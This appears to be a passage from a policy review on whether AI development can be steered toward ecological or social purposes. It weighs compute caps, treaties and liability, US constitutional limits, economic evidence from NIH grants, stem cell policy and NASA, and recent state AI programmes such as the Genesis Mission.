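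A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system lacks one of the three properties. A self-driving car would qualify because it is narrow, a modest personal assistant because it is weak, and a brilliant question-answering system because it is passive. Aguirre would also cap the total computation behind any model's output at 10²⁷ operations and its running speed at 10²⁰ operations a second. He hopes companies would choose not to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) until they could control it, because their own leaders would be at risk.

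In Aguirre's scheme, the strictest liability depends on how capable, general and autonomous a system is, not on what it is for. A capable, general and autonomous system for restoring forests would fall under it, while a narrow one for placing advertisements would not. The scheme uses "narrow AI" to mean a system with limited capability, whatever its purpose.

Some treaty proposals take purpose into account. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, builds on Scher and colleagues' treaty, under which states would move AI chips into monitored data centres to enforce the cap on training. Barnett adds that states should permit some training runs, such as small ones or ones "aimed at narrow, safe domains". Monitors would have to verify that the chips ran only the approved work. If they relied on developers' descriptions, a developer could evade the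 cap by claiming to be training a medical model.

### Drafting, verification and evasion

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks when the parties to a treaty should raise its limit on computation. A good condition would track whether AI had become less risky, but that is hard to establish, and companies with money at stake would try to meet the condition without regard to its purpose. A fixed date is easy to check but may have nothing to do with risk. The same trade-off applies to exemptions, because an exemption for "safe domains" would invite more argument than a limit on the number of operations.

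Finke ranks accuracy above ease of checking for states that fear AI as much as earlier governments feared nuclear war. Finke's preferred treaty would run for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out when development can safely resume. That organisation could also keep and revise a list of exempt domains, so negotiators would not have to define "narrow" permanently.

A cap needs revision too. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. After two years, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 10²⁵ at the slow rate and 3 × 10²² at the fast one. A purpose such as "ecological repair" doesn't need revision as algorithms improve. But legislators who write about purposes often have the wrong kind of AI in mind. Wang and colleagues point to New Mexico's HB 60, which covers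 systems that generate content yet requires developers to disclose the "factors in the data" behind each output. A bank could disclose those factors for a credit score, but not for a chatbot's answer.

The cap is easier to verify than a purpose, at least for now. A handful of factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, and most of the chips' computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, where inspectors can find it. Enforcing a purpose requires someone to track the model after training. Barnett notes that a finished frontier model may need only a few chips to run, and that the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A state that says it has deleted a dangerous model can hardly prove to its rivals that no copy remains. A purpose meant to bind a model for life will therefore be hardest to enforce after someone leaks, steals or publishes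 the weights.

Developers could evade a compute cap by spreading training over many small clusters or by finding more efficient methods, but both take engineering talent and time. They could evade a purpose clause with just a plausible description of the model's purpose, unless the law also requires evidence that is hard to fake.

### Can anyone read a purpose off a training run?

The main objection to binding general-purpose models to a purpose is that nobody can tell what a training run is for from the run itself. The ecological law ran into the same problem. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's procedure avoids this by having the developer declare the purpose beforehand, so that a supervisor can compare the declaration with later use. This would work for the depression detector, because an insurer screening callers is obviously not providing psychiatric care. But for a frontier model, the comparison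 would come after the developer had built the capability.

A developer might still hold back if it expected the supervisor to block its most profitable customers, because success would then be less profitable. Hosted access would help the supervisor do this, since the developer's servers would record what customers did. But the supervisor could block those customers only if the declared purpose excluded them, and a developer free to write its own purpose would write one that allowed them.

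Inspectors would find it easier to identify the purpose of a narrow system. Wang and colleagues explain that the builder of a task-specific model starts with a defined task, collects examples with known answers, and tests the model on examples held back from training. An inspector who found decades of weather records and tests of rainfall forecasts could be fairly sure that the developer was building a weather model. Aguirre suggests that chips could supply cryptographic proof of the code, data and computation used in a training run, which would make it harder for a developer to show inspectors one run and carry out another.

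So an inspector cannot tell a climate assistant from a stock-trading assistant but can tell either one from a weather model. A law that used this difference would in effect ban general-purpose training and exempt a list of specialised fields. It could restrain the race, but it would do so by banning general-purpose training rather than by assigning purposes to models. Such a law would also have to cover developers who tune an existing general model for weather, because, as Wang and colleagues note, the result is still a general-purpose model.

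Courts, unlike chip inspectors, can also read a company's documents. A developer that tells investors its next model will replace office workers will struggle to persuade a judge that it is building a climate tool. This evidence would be most useful in the first few cases. After that, companies would choose their words more carefully, and many could truthfully say that they were pursuing both purposes, which would breach the mandate only if it required a sole purpose.

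### The cost of steering compared with halting

Barnett argues that the machinery "required to steer or slow AI development is largely the same" as for halting it. A purpose mandate steers developers towards better ends, so it may be less gentle than its supporters hope. To be confident that developers are training only certain kinds of model, a state has to monitor training within its borders and verify that rival states are doing the same. Barnett's examples of steering are requirements to use particular safety techniques or to take more care with some research, but the argument applies at least as well to social purposes, because it is probably harder to check why a developer trained a model than whether it used a safety technique.

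The argument depends on how much certainty a state wants. Barnett accepts that comprehensive monitoring may be unnecessary where a government is content with less safety and relies mainly on legal liability or companies' own safety reports. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's register, which relies largely on what developers declare, would likewise need no monitoring of chips. A state could therefore enforce a purpose mandate cheaply, but it would be relying on developers to be honest about their models' purposes, which they have most reason to misdescribe. A strict mandate would require tracking chips and inspecting data centres, and a government that already did both could add a cap on computation at little extra cost.

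### Constitutional limits in the United States

An American law would also have to survive the courts. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines two kinds of safety law: licences for training and releasing models, and secrecy orders for dangerous research. The First Amendment, which protects free speech, affects both. In the 1990s a programmer named Bernstein challenged a rule that required a government licence to share an encryption program. A federal court held that the program was speech, and an appeals court later distinguished source code, which people read, from object code, which only machines read. The case isn't binding precedent, but Mark and Scher infer from it that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms engineers write and discuss but not a model's weights, which no one reads.

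The ecological law would therefore stand a better chance if it controlled the training and release of weights and left publication alone. Even if a court treated model development as speech, Mark and Scher think a licensing scheme could survive because its procedures would protect companies with a grievance. A ban on publishing research would be much harder to defend because the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

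A purpose mandate is harder to defend under the First Amendment than a safety law. The government can argue that a model able to design a virus is dangerous, but it cannot argue that a model is dangerous merely because its purpose isn't ecological. Courts are also especially suspicious of laws that favour some subjects of speech over others. An ecological mandate would permit a climate model and forbid a model for writing novels, whereas a cap on computation would treat them alike. Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect what people write with a model's help, so novelists as well as developers might have grounds to sue.

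Congress would have to pass the mandate itself. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide matters of great economic and political importance, so no regulator could read an ecological mandate into an existing statute. Mark and Scher see little risk from the constitutional guarantee of due process, though they advise lawmakers to spell out what right a company has to develop a model and when that right begins. They worry more that agencies make rules slowly, and that developers might release several new models while officials were still consulting on what counts as ecological.

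## Statistical studies: what it costs to steer research

A government that could not defend or enforce a ban on the wrong purposes could still choose which research to fund. Economists have measured what happens when governments attach a purpose to research funding, mostly in medicine, energy and defence. They usually compare research that a programme steered with similar research that it did not steer, and treat the difference as the programme's effect.

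### Paying scientists to change topic

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awards most of its medical research grants in open competitions, where scientists may propose almost anything that could improve health. It also issues requests for applications, which set money aside for topics it thinks scientists have neglected, such as new tools for studying the microbes in the human body. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used these requests to estimate how much money it takes to get a scientist to change research topics.

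Myers measured the distance between topics with software that the National Library of Medicine uses to find related articles. Two documents get a high score if they share many topics, and rare topics count for more. A topic that appears in one document in 10,000 adds 100 times as much to the score as a topic that appears in one in 100, if the documents cover both topics to the same extent. Myers scored the requests against scientists' earlier publications, which gave about 20 million scientist-request pairs. Scientists applied in roughly one of every 1,800 pairs.

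Myers then compared how the same scientist responded to requests that differed in how much money they offered and how similar they were to the scientist's own work. Large sums also attract rivals, which discourages some scientists from applying. Once Myers accounted for this, the estimated effect of money nearly doubled. Even so, a typical difference in similarity changed the chance of applying three to six times as much as a typical difference in money.

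Myers illustrates the result with a virologist whose last project tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. The next project could test, in the same animals, either a dengue vaccine or a vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV. The HIV-related project is one standard deviation further from the Zika work than the dengue project is, a typical step judging by the spread among NIH applicants. The virologist would have to expect about four times as much grant money to prefer it. *The Economics of Science*, a set of lecture slides by Myers (2023), puts the elasticity at about 0.1, so 10% more money changes similarity by about 1%.

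First-year awards under the NIH's requests were about 9% larger than open awards in the same field and year, or 22% larger when Myers compared grants to the same scientist, far short of four times as large. A small premium was probably enough because the requests mostly drew people who were already working on similar topics. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being among the 1% of scientists whose work was closest to a request had about 100 times the effect on applications of being at the 80th percentile of closeness.

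Myers followed the publications of winners of targeted grants for five years and found that their change of direction lasted. They also published at least as much as winners of open grants, and Myers concludes that their productivity may more than repay the extra cost of targeting.

The estimate of a fourfold price may be too high. NIH staff told Myers that they aim the requests at gaps in the research they fund, and if they offer more money for topics that scientists dislike, the estimate will understate how much money influences scientists. The price is also for persuading scientists who could ignore a request and still enter the open competition. A purpose mandate that covered all the money would leave them no such alternative.

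Agencies can also broaden a purpose before any scientist sees it. After the Zika outbreak of 2016–17, Congress used its spending bill to ask for Zika research, but the NIH included Zika vaccines in a request for countermeasures against many emerging viruses and drug-resistant bacteria.

### The 2001 limits on stem cell funding

In August 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body but were obtained by destroying embryos. Federal money could pay only for work on cell lines (self-renewing cultures) that already existed. Like the 1969 rule on military research, the policy applied to only one source of money, so scientists could still study new lines with funding from companies, donors or states.

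Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated the effect by counting the American and foreign papers that cited 16 founding papers on human embryonic stem cells up to 2007. For comparison, they did the same with 51 founding papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. That field also took off in the United States in 1998 and seemed just as important to biologists, but it faced no new limit. If American work fell behind foreign work on stem cells but not on RNA interference, the policy was the likely reason.

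By this measure, American stem cell research was 35 to 40% below its expected level. The shortfall was 59% in 2002 and 2003 and averaged 29% from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 the gap was no longer statistically significant.

Private money helped some institutions recover. Output at the 25 leading American universities fell about a third below the expected level, but recovered almost fully after 2003. Output at other American institutions fell 46% below the expected level and recovered only in part. Harvard founded a stem cell institute in 2004 and had about $50 million from donors by 2006, though it had to keep this work physically separate from anything the federal government paid for. Furman and colleagues estimate that private funding for the field roughly matched public funding. State governments also promised money, but the first state grants, in New Jersey, came in December 2005, after the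 recovery had begun.

Foreign partners also helped. American papers with foreign co-authors dipped in 2001 and then kept up with expected levels, while papers by Americans alone fell further behind.

Some of the damage came from uncertainty. American output was already 51% below expectations in 2001, although the policy dates from August and a project takes six months to a year to be published. The new administration had put the NIH's first round of stem cell proposals on hold while it decided on a policy.

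In *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) reach a different conclusion about the overall effect. They grouped countries by policy, including "flexible" countries, such as Britain, Israel and China, which permitted the research, and "constrained" ones, such as Germany and Italy, which typically made it illegal. They then collected all the papers they could find on human embryonic stem cells up to 2010, 1,847 in total, and compared each group's share of them with its share of papers in two unrestricted fields.

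| Share of papers from | Human embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNA interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Flexible countries | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| Constrained countries | 11% | 28% | 25% |

The American share was as large as in the other fields, and Vakili and colleagues conclude that the policy had no significant aggregate effect on American research. Their result differs from that of Furman and colleagues partly because of timing. Scientists published only 42 papers on human embryonic stem cells in the five years after the first major study, so an early shortfall barely changes a total that runs to 2010. The choice of comparison also matters. When Furman and colleagues used other stem cell research as the comparison instead of RNA interference, the American shortfall was clear only in 2002 and 2003. They trust that comparison less because scientists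 who gave up embryonic cells could easily move to other kinds. Their own estimate depends on citations to a handful of papers.

Constrained countries produced less than half the share they had in the other fields. A ban on the work therefore seems to have had a much larger effect than a condition on one source of funding. The comparison is rough, since Vakili and colleagues sorted countries partly by judgement, and countries with little interest in the research may have been more willing to ban it.

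The American policy also changed where research was done. From 2002 to 2010, American stem cell scientists wrote papers with partners in countries with flexible policies 3.9 times as often as with partners in countries with restrictive ones, compared with 1.5 times in the other fields. Within the United States, output rose in states that funded the research early, such as California and Massachusetts, and after about 2007 it fell in states that never did. Vakili and colleagues also cite interviews in China, India and Brazil, where several people said that American reluctance had made the wider field of regenerative medicine a strategic one to enter.

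### Clean technology

A tax can redirect researchers whom the government doesn't pay. In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, Aghion and colleagues (2016) divided car industry patents from 80 countries into clean ones, for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles, and dirty ones, for combustion engines. Firms that faced higher fuel prices, taxes included, had more clean patents and fewer dirty ones than firms that faced lower prices. Firms also tended to keep inventing the same kind of technology, much as Myers's scientists stayed near their earlier papers. However, the study measures patents, and a firm can patent an electric motor without selling any electric cars.

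Later work on energy grants found that publicly funded invention spreads beyond the field the government had in mind. Myers summarises a 2022 study, written with Lauren Lanahan, of US Department of Energy grants, which pay small firms between $150,000 and $1 million to work on inventions the department has asked for. Some states top up the federal award by 25 to 100%, so a technology gets a windfall if the firms working on it happen to be in those states. Myers and Lanahan compared technologies with larger and smaller windfalls and estimated that an extra $1 million led to about three more patents worldwide, with grant recipients filing only a quarter of them and foreign inventors 40%.

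Judged by their wording, 37% of the patents closely matched what the department had asked for, and the other 63% were less closely related. These figures depend on the assumption that states did not introduce the bonuses in response to trends in the technologies concerned, and each patent counts equally, whether trivial or important.

Medical grants also have effects outside their intended field. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019, also summarised by Myers) studied funding windfalls that arise because the NIH funds applications by rank rather than by score. An extra $10 million led to 2.3 more patents by companies, half of them for diseases other than the one the NIH meant to fund. Companies that patented more in one area did not patent less in others. If AI developers responded in the same way, a subsidy for ecological AI would add ecological work without reducing frontier work, and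 some of the resulting techniques would be used at the frontier.

### War and space research

Some public programmes have been large enough to change what a whole country invents. During the Second World War, the US Office of Scientific Research and Development ran dozens of programmes, including early work on atomic fission. Medical research in the war years led to mass-produced penicillin and a flu vaccine. In *America, Jump-Started* (2023), Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat used data on all the inventions the office funded. They found that this funding created clusters of technology firms across the country and increased start-ups and jobs, with effects that lasted until at least the 1970s. It also permanently shifted American invention towards the fields the office had funded.

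A country at war is unusual in having one urgent customer for research and little argument about priorities. In *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, Gross and Sampat caution against applying the wartime experience too widely, though they think parts of the model remain useful in a crisis.

The space race had a narrower purpose, and advocates of public missions often cite it as the model. The budget of NASA, the US space agency, rose from about $7 billion in 1961 to $51 billion in 1966 (in 2021 dollars), when it made up 4.4% of federal spending. In *Moonshot*, Kantor and Whalley (2023) studied how this spending affected manufacturing in large urban counties between 1947 and 1992.

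The researchers read declassified CIA reports to see which technologies the Soviet space programme used, then searched for those technologies in American patents from before 1958. This showed which industries in which counties happened to have the right skills before the space race began. They compared these industries with others, before and after it began. Comparing places that won NASA contracts with places that didn't would have been misleading, because NASA hired firms that were already good at the work.

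Output, employment and investment grew faster in the industries with the right skills, and inventors moved towards them. Each dollar NASA paid contractors added about $1.60 to manufacturing output, which is close to what economists find for ordinary government spending. Kantor and Whalley detected no gain in productivity at neighbouring firms. They may have missed some, since their data exclude universities, NASA's own research centres and everything outside manufacturing.

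The article's published version, Kantor and Whalley (2025), calls the economic effects "only modest". Kantor told Florida State University (2026) that the outcomes were "far more targeted and mission-driven than people often assume".

A concentrated purpose changed where people invented things and, in the wartime case, also what they invented. The space programme got its results largely by hiring people who were already close to the goal, as the NIH did with its much smaller requests. But neither purpose restrained anyone, because the wartime office was trying to win a war and NASA was trying to beat the Soviet Union to the Moon, which gave both a reason to hurry.

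### What carries over to AI

Frontier developers get most of their money from investors and customers, so they depend on government grants even less than Harvard's stem cell researchers did. If the US government restricted its AI research grants to ecological ends, this would mainly affect university laboratories, which aren't leading the race. To affect a frontier developer, the government would have to attach the purpose to something the developer couldn't easily get elsewhere.

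The price that Myers found probably doesn't apply to AI. Changing topic is expensive in biomedicine partly because a single piece of laboratory equipment can cost more than $100,000 and expertise takes years to build. A general-purpose model can move from contract law to forestry with a little extra training, so a government might persuade a developer to take on ecological work for much less than four times the usual money. But the developer could deliver a forestry model and put the same chips back to work on its next chatbot within days. Myers's scientists stayed with their new topics, presumably in part because moving back would also have been expensive.

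Hopenhayn and Squintani's model suggests that a developer would demand far more compensation to give up general-purpose training than researchers would to make a small move between neighbouring topics. Myers's estimates come only from those small moves, so we can't use them to estimate how much more.

Taxes look more promising than grants because they reach private money. But a fuel tax works because pumps measure fuel by the litre. Purpose can't be measured that way, and a tax on computation would fall equally on a climate model and a chatbot. A legislature might do better to tax what developers earn, with a lower rate on sales to customers such as flood agencies and forestry services, since invoices at least record who the customer is. This would shrink the prize for everything else, the remedy implied by the race models in Section 2, although customers would have an incentive to pass themselves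 off as ecological.

Private research also moves when costs differ from place to place. Wilson (2009), another study that Myers cites, looked at tax credits for research in American states. Research in a state rose by about 2.5% in the long run when that state made it 1% cheaper, and fell by about the same percentage when other states did so. Wilson concluded that the competition between states was zero-sum. If the same holds in reverse, a state that made frontier training more expensive would mostly push it to other states. A national mandate would be harder to escape because moving abroad costs more than moving to another state, but the stem cell policy sent some work abroad even without requiring anyone to leave.

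A delay matters more in AI than it did in stem cell research. American stem cell researchers took until 2007 to close the gap that opened in 2001, partly by writing papers with the foreign scientists who had pulled ahead. Frontier AI developers are much less likely to share their methods with rivals, and a setback of the same length would be more than enough to lose the narrow American lead over Chinese models.

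## Programme evaluations: public missions and state AI programmes

The grants and taxes in Section 4 each change the reward for one kind of work. Some economists want governments to go further and organise research, regulation and public purchasing around a social goal, and several governments now run AI programmes on roughly this model. Evaluators have studied such missions in other fields for decades. The AI programmes are too new to evaluate in this way, but their founding documents and budgets show what their purposes cover and whether they exclude any frontier work.

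### The case for missions

*Mission-oriented innovation policies* (Mazzucato, 2018) sets out criteria for a good mission. It should inspire the public, have a measurable target and a deadline, be difficult but feasible, involve many industries and disciplines, and leave room for different solutions. One example is a plastic-free ocean. Within five to ten years, Europe would cut the plastic entering the sea by 90% and collect more than half of what is already there. Some teams might build collection stations at sea while others worked on packaging, and the mission could continue if any one of them failed.

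In the textbook account, governments intervene when a market fails, for example by taxing pollution. Mazzucato wants governments to also create markets, by investing at every stage from basic research to large-scale use, until companies expect growth and invest too. State development banks did some of this after the 2008 financial crisis, when private banks were lending less. They more than tripled their clean energy investment between 2007 and 2012.

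Mazzucato also wants the public to share in the rewards. The US Department of Energy guaranteed loans of about $500 million to Solyndra, a solar panel maker, and $465 million to Tesla. Solyndra failed, and the government had no stake in Tesla's later success to offset the loss. The IMF's *Policy with a Purpose* (2024) lists conditions that governments could attach to public money, including commitments to net-zero emissions, affordable access to the resulting products, and the sharing or reinvestment of profits.

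The conditions attached to public support are the part of mission policy most likely to restrain a frontier developer. A government that supplied land, electricity or chips could require inspections or a slower pace in return. But none of the conditions on the IMF's list concerns pace or capability, and the requirement to reinvest profits could have the opposite effect, because a frontier developer would probably spend them on training.

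*Industrial Policy with Conditionalities* (Mazzucato and Rodrik, 2023) classifies such conditions, in Venugopalan's summary, by the behaviour they target, whether their terms are fixed or negotiable, how the parties share risks and rewards, and how measurable compliance is. Compliance would be hard to measure if a condition required a developer to work "for ecological ends". A requirement to sell a flood-forecasting service to poor countries at cost would be easy to check, but it would not restrict the developer's other work.

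In *Governing artificial intelligence in the public interest*, Mazzucato, Schaake and colleagues (2022) applied these ideas to AI. They objected that countries were competing for leadership in AI by supporting the industry generally, while paying too little attention to what it produced. They wanted governments to shape the market towards public interests and to agree on a bolder global agenda for technology. They also pointed out that large technology companies still profit from public investment that began in the 1950s, which gives the public some claim to a say. Their recommendations would change the direction of AI development and affect its speed only incidentally, if at all.

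### Missions and diffusion

The term "mission-oriented" had a less flattering sense in the 1980s. In *Does Technology Policy Matter?*, Ergas compared seven industrial countries and found that the mission-oriented ones, the United States, Britain and France, concentrated public research money on a few strategic technologies and a few large firms. Officials set the goals centrally, and the main reason for the spending was national sovereignty. Germany, Switzerland and Sweden had "diffusion-oriented" policies, which helped ordinary firms adopt new technology through vocational training, industrial standards and cooperative research, while Japan combined the two approaches.

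| Country | Defence share of government research spending, 1981 | Share of public research funding going to research-intensive industries, 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 54% | 88% |
| Britain | 49% | 95% |
| France | 39% | 91% |
| Sweden | 15% | 71% |
| Switzerland | 12% | not given |
| Germany | 9% | 67% |
| Japan | 2% | 21% |

Ergas judged missions by whether they met their technical goals, finished on time and within budget, and succeeded commercially. No country did very well. Britain probably did worst, partly because officials had little incentive to take risks and were reluctant to end failing projects. French agencies were more capable, but those that completed a mission tended to invent another, often in a field they knew less about. In the United States, Congress ended unsuccessful civilian projects, such as a supersonic passenger plane, but had much less control over military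 ones. If this pattern still holds, an American AI programme with an ecological purpose would be easier to cancel than one with a military purpose.

Missions led directly to few commercial products in the United States, France or Britain. The indirect benefits, mainly skills and technical knowledge, spread faster in the United States, where 2 to 3% of scientists and engineers moved between universities and industry each year, compared with well under 0.5% in France. More than 15,000 American firms also had research laboratories that could use the knowledge gained from a mission, compared with about 1,500 in France and 800 in Britain. Ergas warns that few studies had examined these effects and that their conclusions often reflected the researchers' views on defence spending. If the comparison is right, techniques developed for a mission are more likely to reach companies with other purposes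 in the United States than in France or Britain.

Mazzucato acknowledges that older missions in defence, nuclear power and aerospace involved few firms and did little to spread their results. Newer missions are supposed to involve many organisations and share what they learn. This approach is plainly better for a mission such as cleaning up the sea, but its effect on a capability race is less certain. Sharing techniques helps followers catch up, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a narrower lead made corner-cutting more likely.

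### What evaluators have found

The European Union has the largest set of missions built on Mazzucato's criteria. Since 2021 it has run five, on cancer, climate adaptation, soil, oceans and waters, and climate-neutral cities. Most have numerical goals for 2030, such as making 100 cities climate-neutral. Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, funds them.

The European Commission's *EU Missions two years on* (2023) was the first official assessment of the missions, and readers drew opposite conclusions from it. The Commission's announcement, reproduced in VLAIO's *Horizon Europe*, described the missions as on track for 2030. The Commission proposed raising their share of the programme's second pillar, which funds research on social and industrial problems, from 10% to 11%, or over €3 billion for 2024–2027. It also began preparing a sixth mission. SwissCore's *Missions are on track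 to reach their 2030 goals* (2023) noted that people involved in the programme remained critical. The European Parliament (2025) said the assessment was not positive at all, because it showed that the missions had failed on core objectives such as attracting outside money, and saw no significant change since.

The EU missions' failure to attract outside money matters most for an AI race, because private investors pay for most frontier AI. The missions share about €750 million a year in total, which can redirect a large industry only if companies also invest. The OECD's 2024 review of net-zero missions found a similar weakness. Those missions had improved planning and coordination, but they had not yet reached far beyond technological research or attracted enough private partners and money.

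Vague goals make results hard to judge. A consortium evaluating Horizon Europe's contribution to the green transition had to define "green transition" before it could judge the missions' part in it, as one of its members explains in Technopolis Group's *Critical optimism*. Table.Media's *Fighting cancer* (2026) reports that in 2026 the EU's auditors found uncertain funding, overlapping projects and few measurable targets in the EU's plan to fight cancer, which is separate from the cancer mission. The Commission nevertheless kept missions in its proposal for the next research programme, which the European Court of Auditors (2026) puts at €175 billion for 2028–2034.

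### Critics and replies

Critics argue that vague goals make it easier for companies to capture a programme, meaning that they bend it to their own interests. Mazzucato agrees that this can happen when a mission is too broad, so she wants precise targets and intermediate goals. Venugopalan likewise argues that companies easily capture conditions that governments leave implicit. Supporters and critics therefore disagree mainly about whether governments can write precise goals and keep to them. The European record gives the critics some support, since the EU adopted Mazzucato's criteria and its evaluators still struggled to show results. But two years was a short time to judge goals set for 2030.

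Mazzucato considers ordinary cost-benefit analysis too static for evaluating policies that create new markets, and asks governments to tolerate failed projects as part of a portfolio. That is reasonable for research, where many projects fail. But if any single failure can count as learning, evaluators can tell that a mission isn't working only by checking its overall target. Without a measurable target, a failing mission could continue indefinitely.

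Conditions also cause delays. The EU lets member states subsidise certain large industrial projects if Brussels approves the terms, and approval routinely takes four to five years, according to the NEIS Center's *Industrial Policy Conditionality*. Several generations of AI models would be released and replaced in that time. The delay would slow a developer that depended on the subsidy, but a frontier developer would raise the money elsewhere.

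A more basic problem for restraint is that missions let researchers choose their methods, which supporters count as a strength. Mazzucato asks governments to set the outcome and let researchers decide how to reach it. A government that set a target for ocean plastic and then banned general-purpose models from the project would break this rule. If a larger model designed better packaging, a government running the mission well would buy that model. Missions thus tend to increase demand for whatever technology works best, and can restrain frontier AI only where specialised tools work better or cost less.

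### The Genesis Mission

President Trump created the largest American programme of this kind by executive order in November 2025. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), describes a national effort to use AI for scientific discovery, led by the Department of Energy. The department is to build a platform that combines supercomputers, federal scientific data, AI agents and automated laboratories. The order also calls for "domain-specific foundation models", large models for particular sciences, which are the part of the programme most like the specialised AI that a strict purpose mandate would permit.

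The order required a list of at least 20 challenges in fields such as biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors. By July 2026, more than 15 agencies had joined and federal commitments had passed $5 billion, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). The mission's challenges include the causes of childhood cancer, a cheaper and more reliable electricity grid, and the conservation of water and public lands. They also include designing nuclear weapon components faster and using frontier AI to develop better chips, partly for AI computing. A purpose that covers both conservation and nuclear weapons excludes very little, and the chip project could directly help developers train larger models.

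The mission's overall goal is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. The goal has a deadline and a number, as Mazzucato recommends, but scientists have no agreed unit of productivity. If officials counted papers, AI could double the total without producing any useful discoveries. The think tank IFP's *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission* urges the department to promise quantifiable outcomes and Congress to require clarity about concrete goals. The Secretary of Energy must revise the list of challenges every year to fit, among other things, the administration's research priorities, so the mission's purpose can change without a vote in Congress.

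The order binds federal agencies, not AI companies. It applies only as far as Congress funds it, and it gives nobody a right to enforce it in court, even if officials neglect conservation in favour of weapons. The department must report each year on the platform, its users, its partnerships and its scientific results, but it need not report which research lost funding.

### China, Europe and the Paris initiatives

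Other programmes differ in size and purpose, but none of them forbids the training of a frontier model.

| Programme | Stated purpose | Money | Legal force | Work excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission, United States | Double the productivity of science in a decade | Over $5 billion in federal commitments | Executive order | None stated |
| AI Plus, China | Spread AI through the economy and public services | No single budget | Government policy for ministries and provinces | None at the frontier |
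| InvestAI, EU | Build European computing power and AI companies | Goal of €200 billion, mostly private | Investment initiative | None at the frontier |
| RAISE, EU | AI for science | €107 million for a pilot | Research grants | Military applications |
| AI Opportunities Action Plan, Britain | Growth and better public services | £14 billion promised by companies, plus public money | Government policy | None at the frontier |
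| Current AI | AI in the public interest | $400 million at launch | Voluntary partnership | None for others |
| Coalition for Sustainable AI | Reduce AI's environmental damage | No common fund | Voluntary partnership | None |

China's AI Plus policy is closer to what Ergas called diffusion. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, told ministries and provinces to bring AI into industry, science, consumer goods, health care and government. It set adoption targets for AI agents and new smart devices of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. A company can help meet these targets with a cheap model some months behind the best. The policy might therefore draw some effort towards applications. But it also calls for stronger base models and more computing power, and widespread adoption would give the developers of those models more revenue.

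The European Commission announced InvestAI at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. It includes €20 billion for "gigafactories", data centres large enough to train very capable models, so a programme with a public mission is funding entry into the race. Britain's plan aims to increase publicly controlled computing power twentyfold by 2030. *Governing AI for the public interest* (Arab News, 2025), a commentary on that plan, argues that governments must also move beyond unbalanced relationships with the big technology companies. Public data centres could help with this if universities and small firms used them for work the market neglects, but using them to build national champions would add competitors to the race.

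RAISE, a much smaller scheme that began in November 2025, pools computing power, data and expertise for scientists who use AI. Its money comes from Horizon Europe, whose founding law does contain a binding purpose clause, limiting research to civil applications. That clause can exclude a missile project but would allow a frontier model for chemists. The European Parliament wants the next programme to stay civilian but make greater use of research with dual-use potential.

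Current AI, also launched in Paris, is a partnership of governments, foundations and companies, including France and Google. It pays for open data, open software and other public goods, and aims to raise $2.5 billion over five years. Its grants could allow others to build useful AI without a frontier laboratory, for example by opening health data to university researchers. But it has no power over frontier developers, including Google, one of its backers.

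France, the UN's environment programme and its telecommunications agency started the Coalition for Sustainable AI at the same summit. The coalition's ecological purpose covers both AI's use of energy, water and materials and the use of AI for the climate. More efficient hardware would make each calculation cheaper and less damaging, but a developer short of electricity could use the electricity saved to train a larger model. An ecological mandate to improve efficiency could therefore speed up the race, a problem that a cap on total energy use would avoid.

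### Do missions take resources from the race?

The evidence so far suggests that the Genesis Mission takes money mainly from other science. Most of its funding comes from the Energy Department's regular budget, according to IFP. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that when the White House announced the pledge, its science adviser acknowledged that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027. *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026) describes cuts facing the agencies that lead the work. In an interview for *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Darío Gil, who runs the mission, disputed reports that the department was diverting research funds to it. Even if the reports are right, taking money from other research doesn't slow AI companies such as Anthropic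 or OpenAI.

Eleven AI companies promised the Genesis Mission $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026). Nvidia and AMD, which sell chips, account for $1.5 billion of this, and OpenAI for $200 million. Chips that scientists are using cannot be used to train the next model at the same time. But a credit's face value is usually more than it costs the company to honour, and the company gains users, expert feedback and a closer relationship with a large customer.

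The federal commitments to Genesis are also small compared with industry spending. The four largest American cloud companies spent more than $300 billion on data centres and other capital equipment in 2025, about 60 times as much. A programme of this size could hardly deprive the race of money or chips, or add much to the industry's budget.

The Genesis Mission's larger contribution may come through the knowledge it spreads and the demand it creates. Large teams applying for a $293 million funding round had to include industry partners, and companies outnumbered universities, national laboratories and nonprofit organisations among the participants in the first 278 awards. If Ergas was right about how quickly knowledge spreads in America, these companies will apply what they learn to their other work. Some of the projects also aim at the frontier. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department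 Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) presents 18 further projects as advancing "Super Intelligence (SI) for science" and counts 297 projects in the first year.

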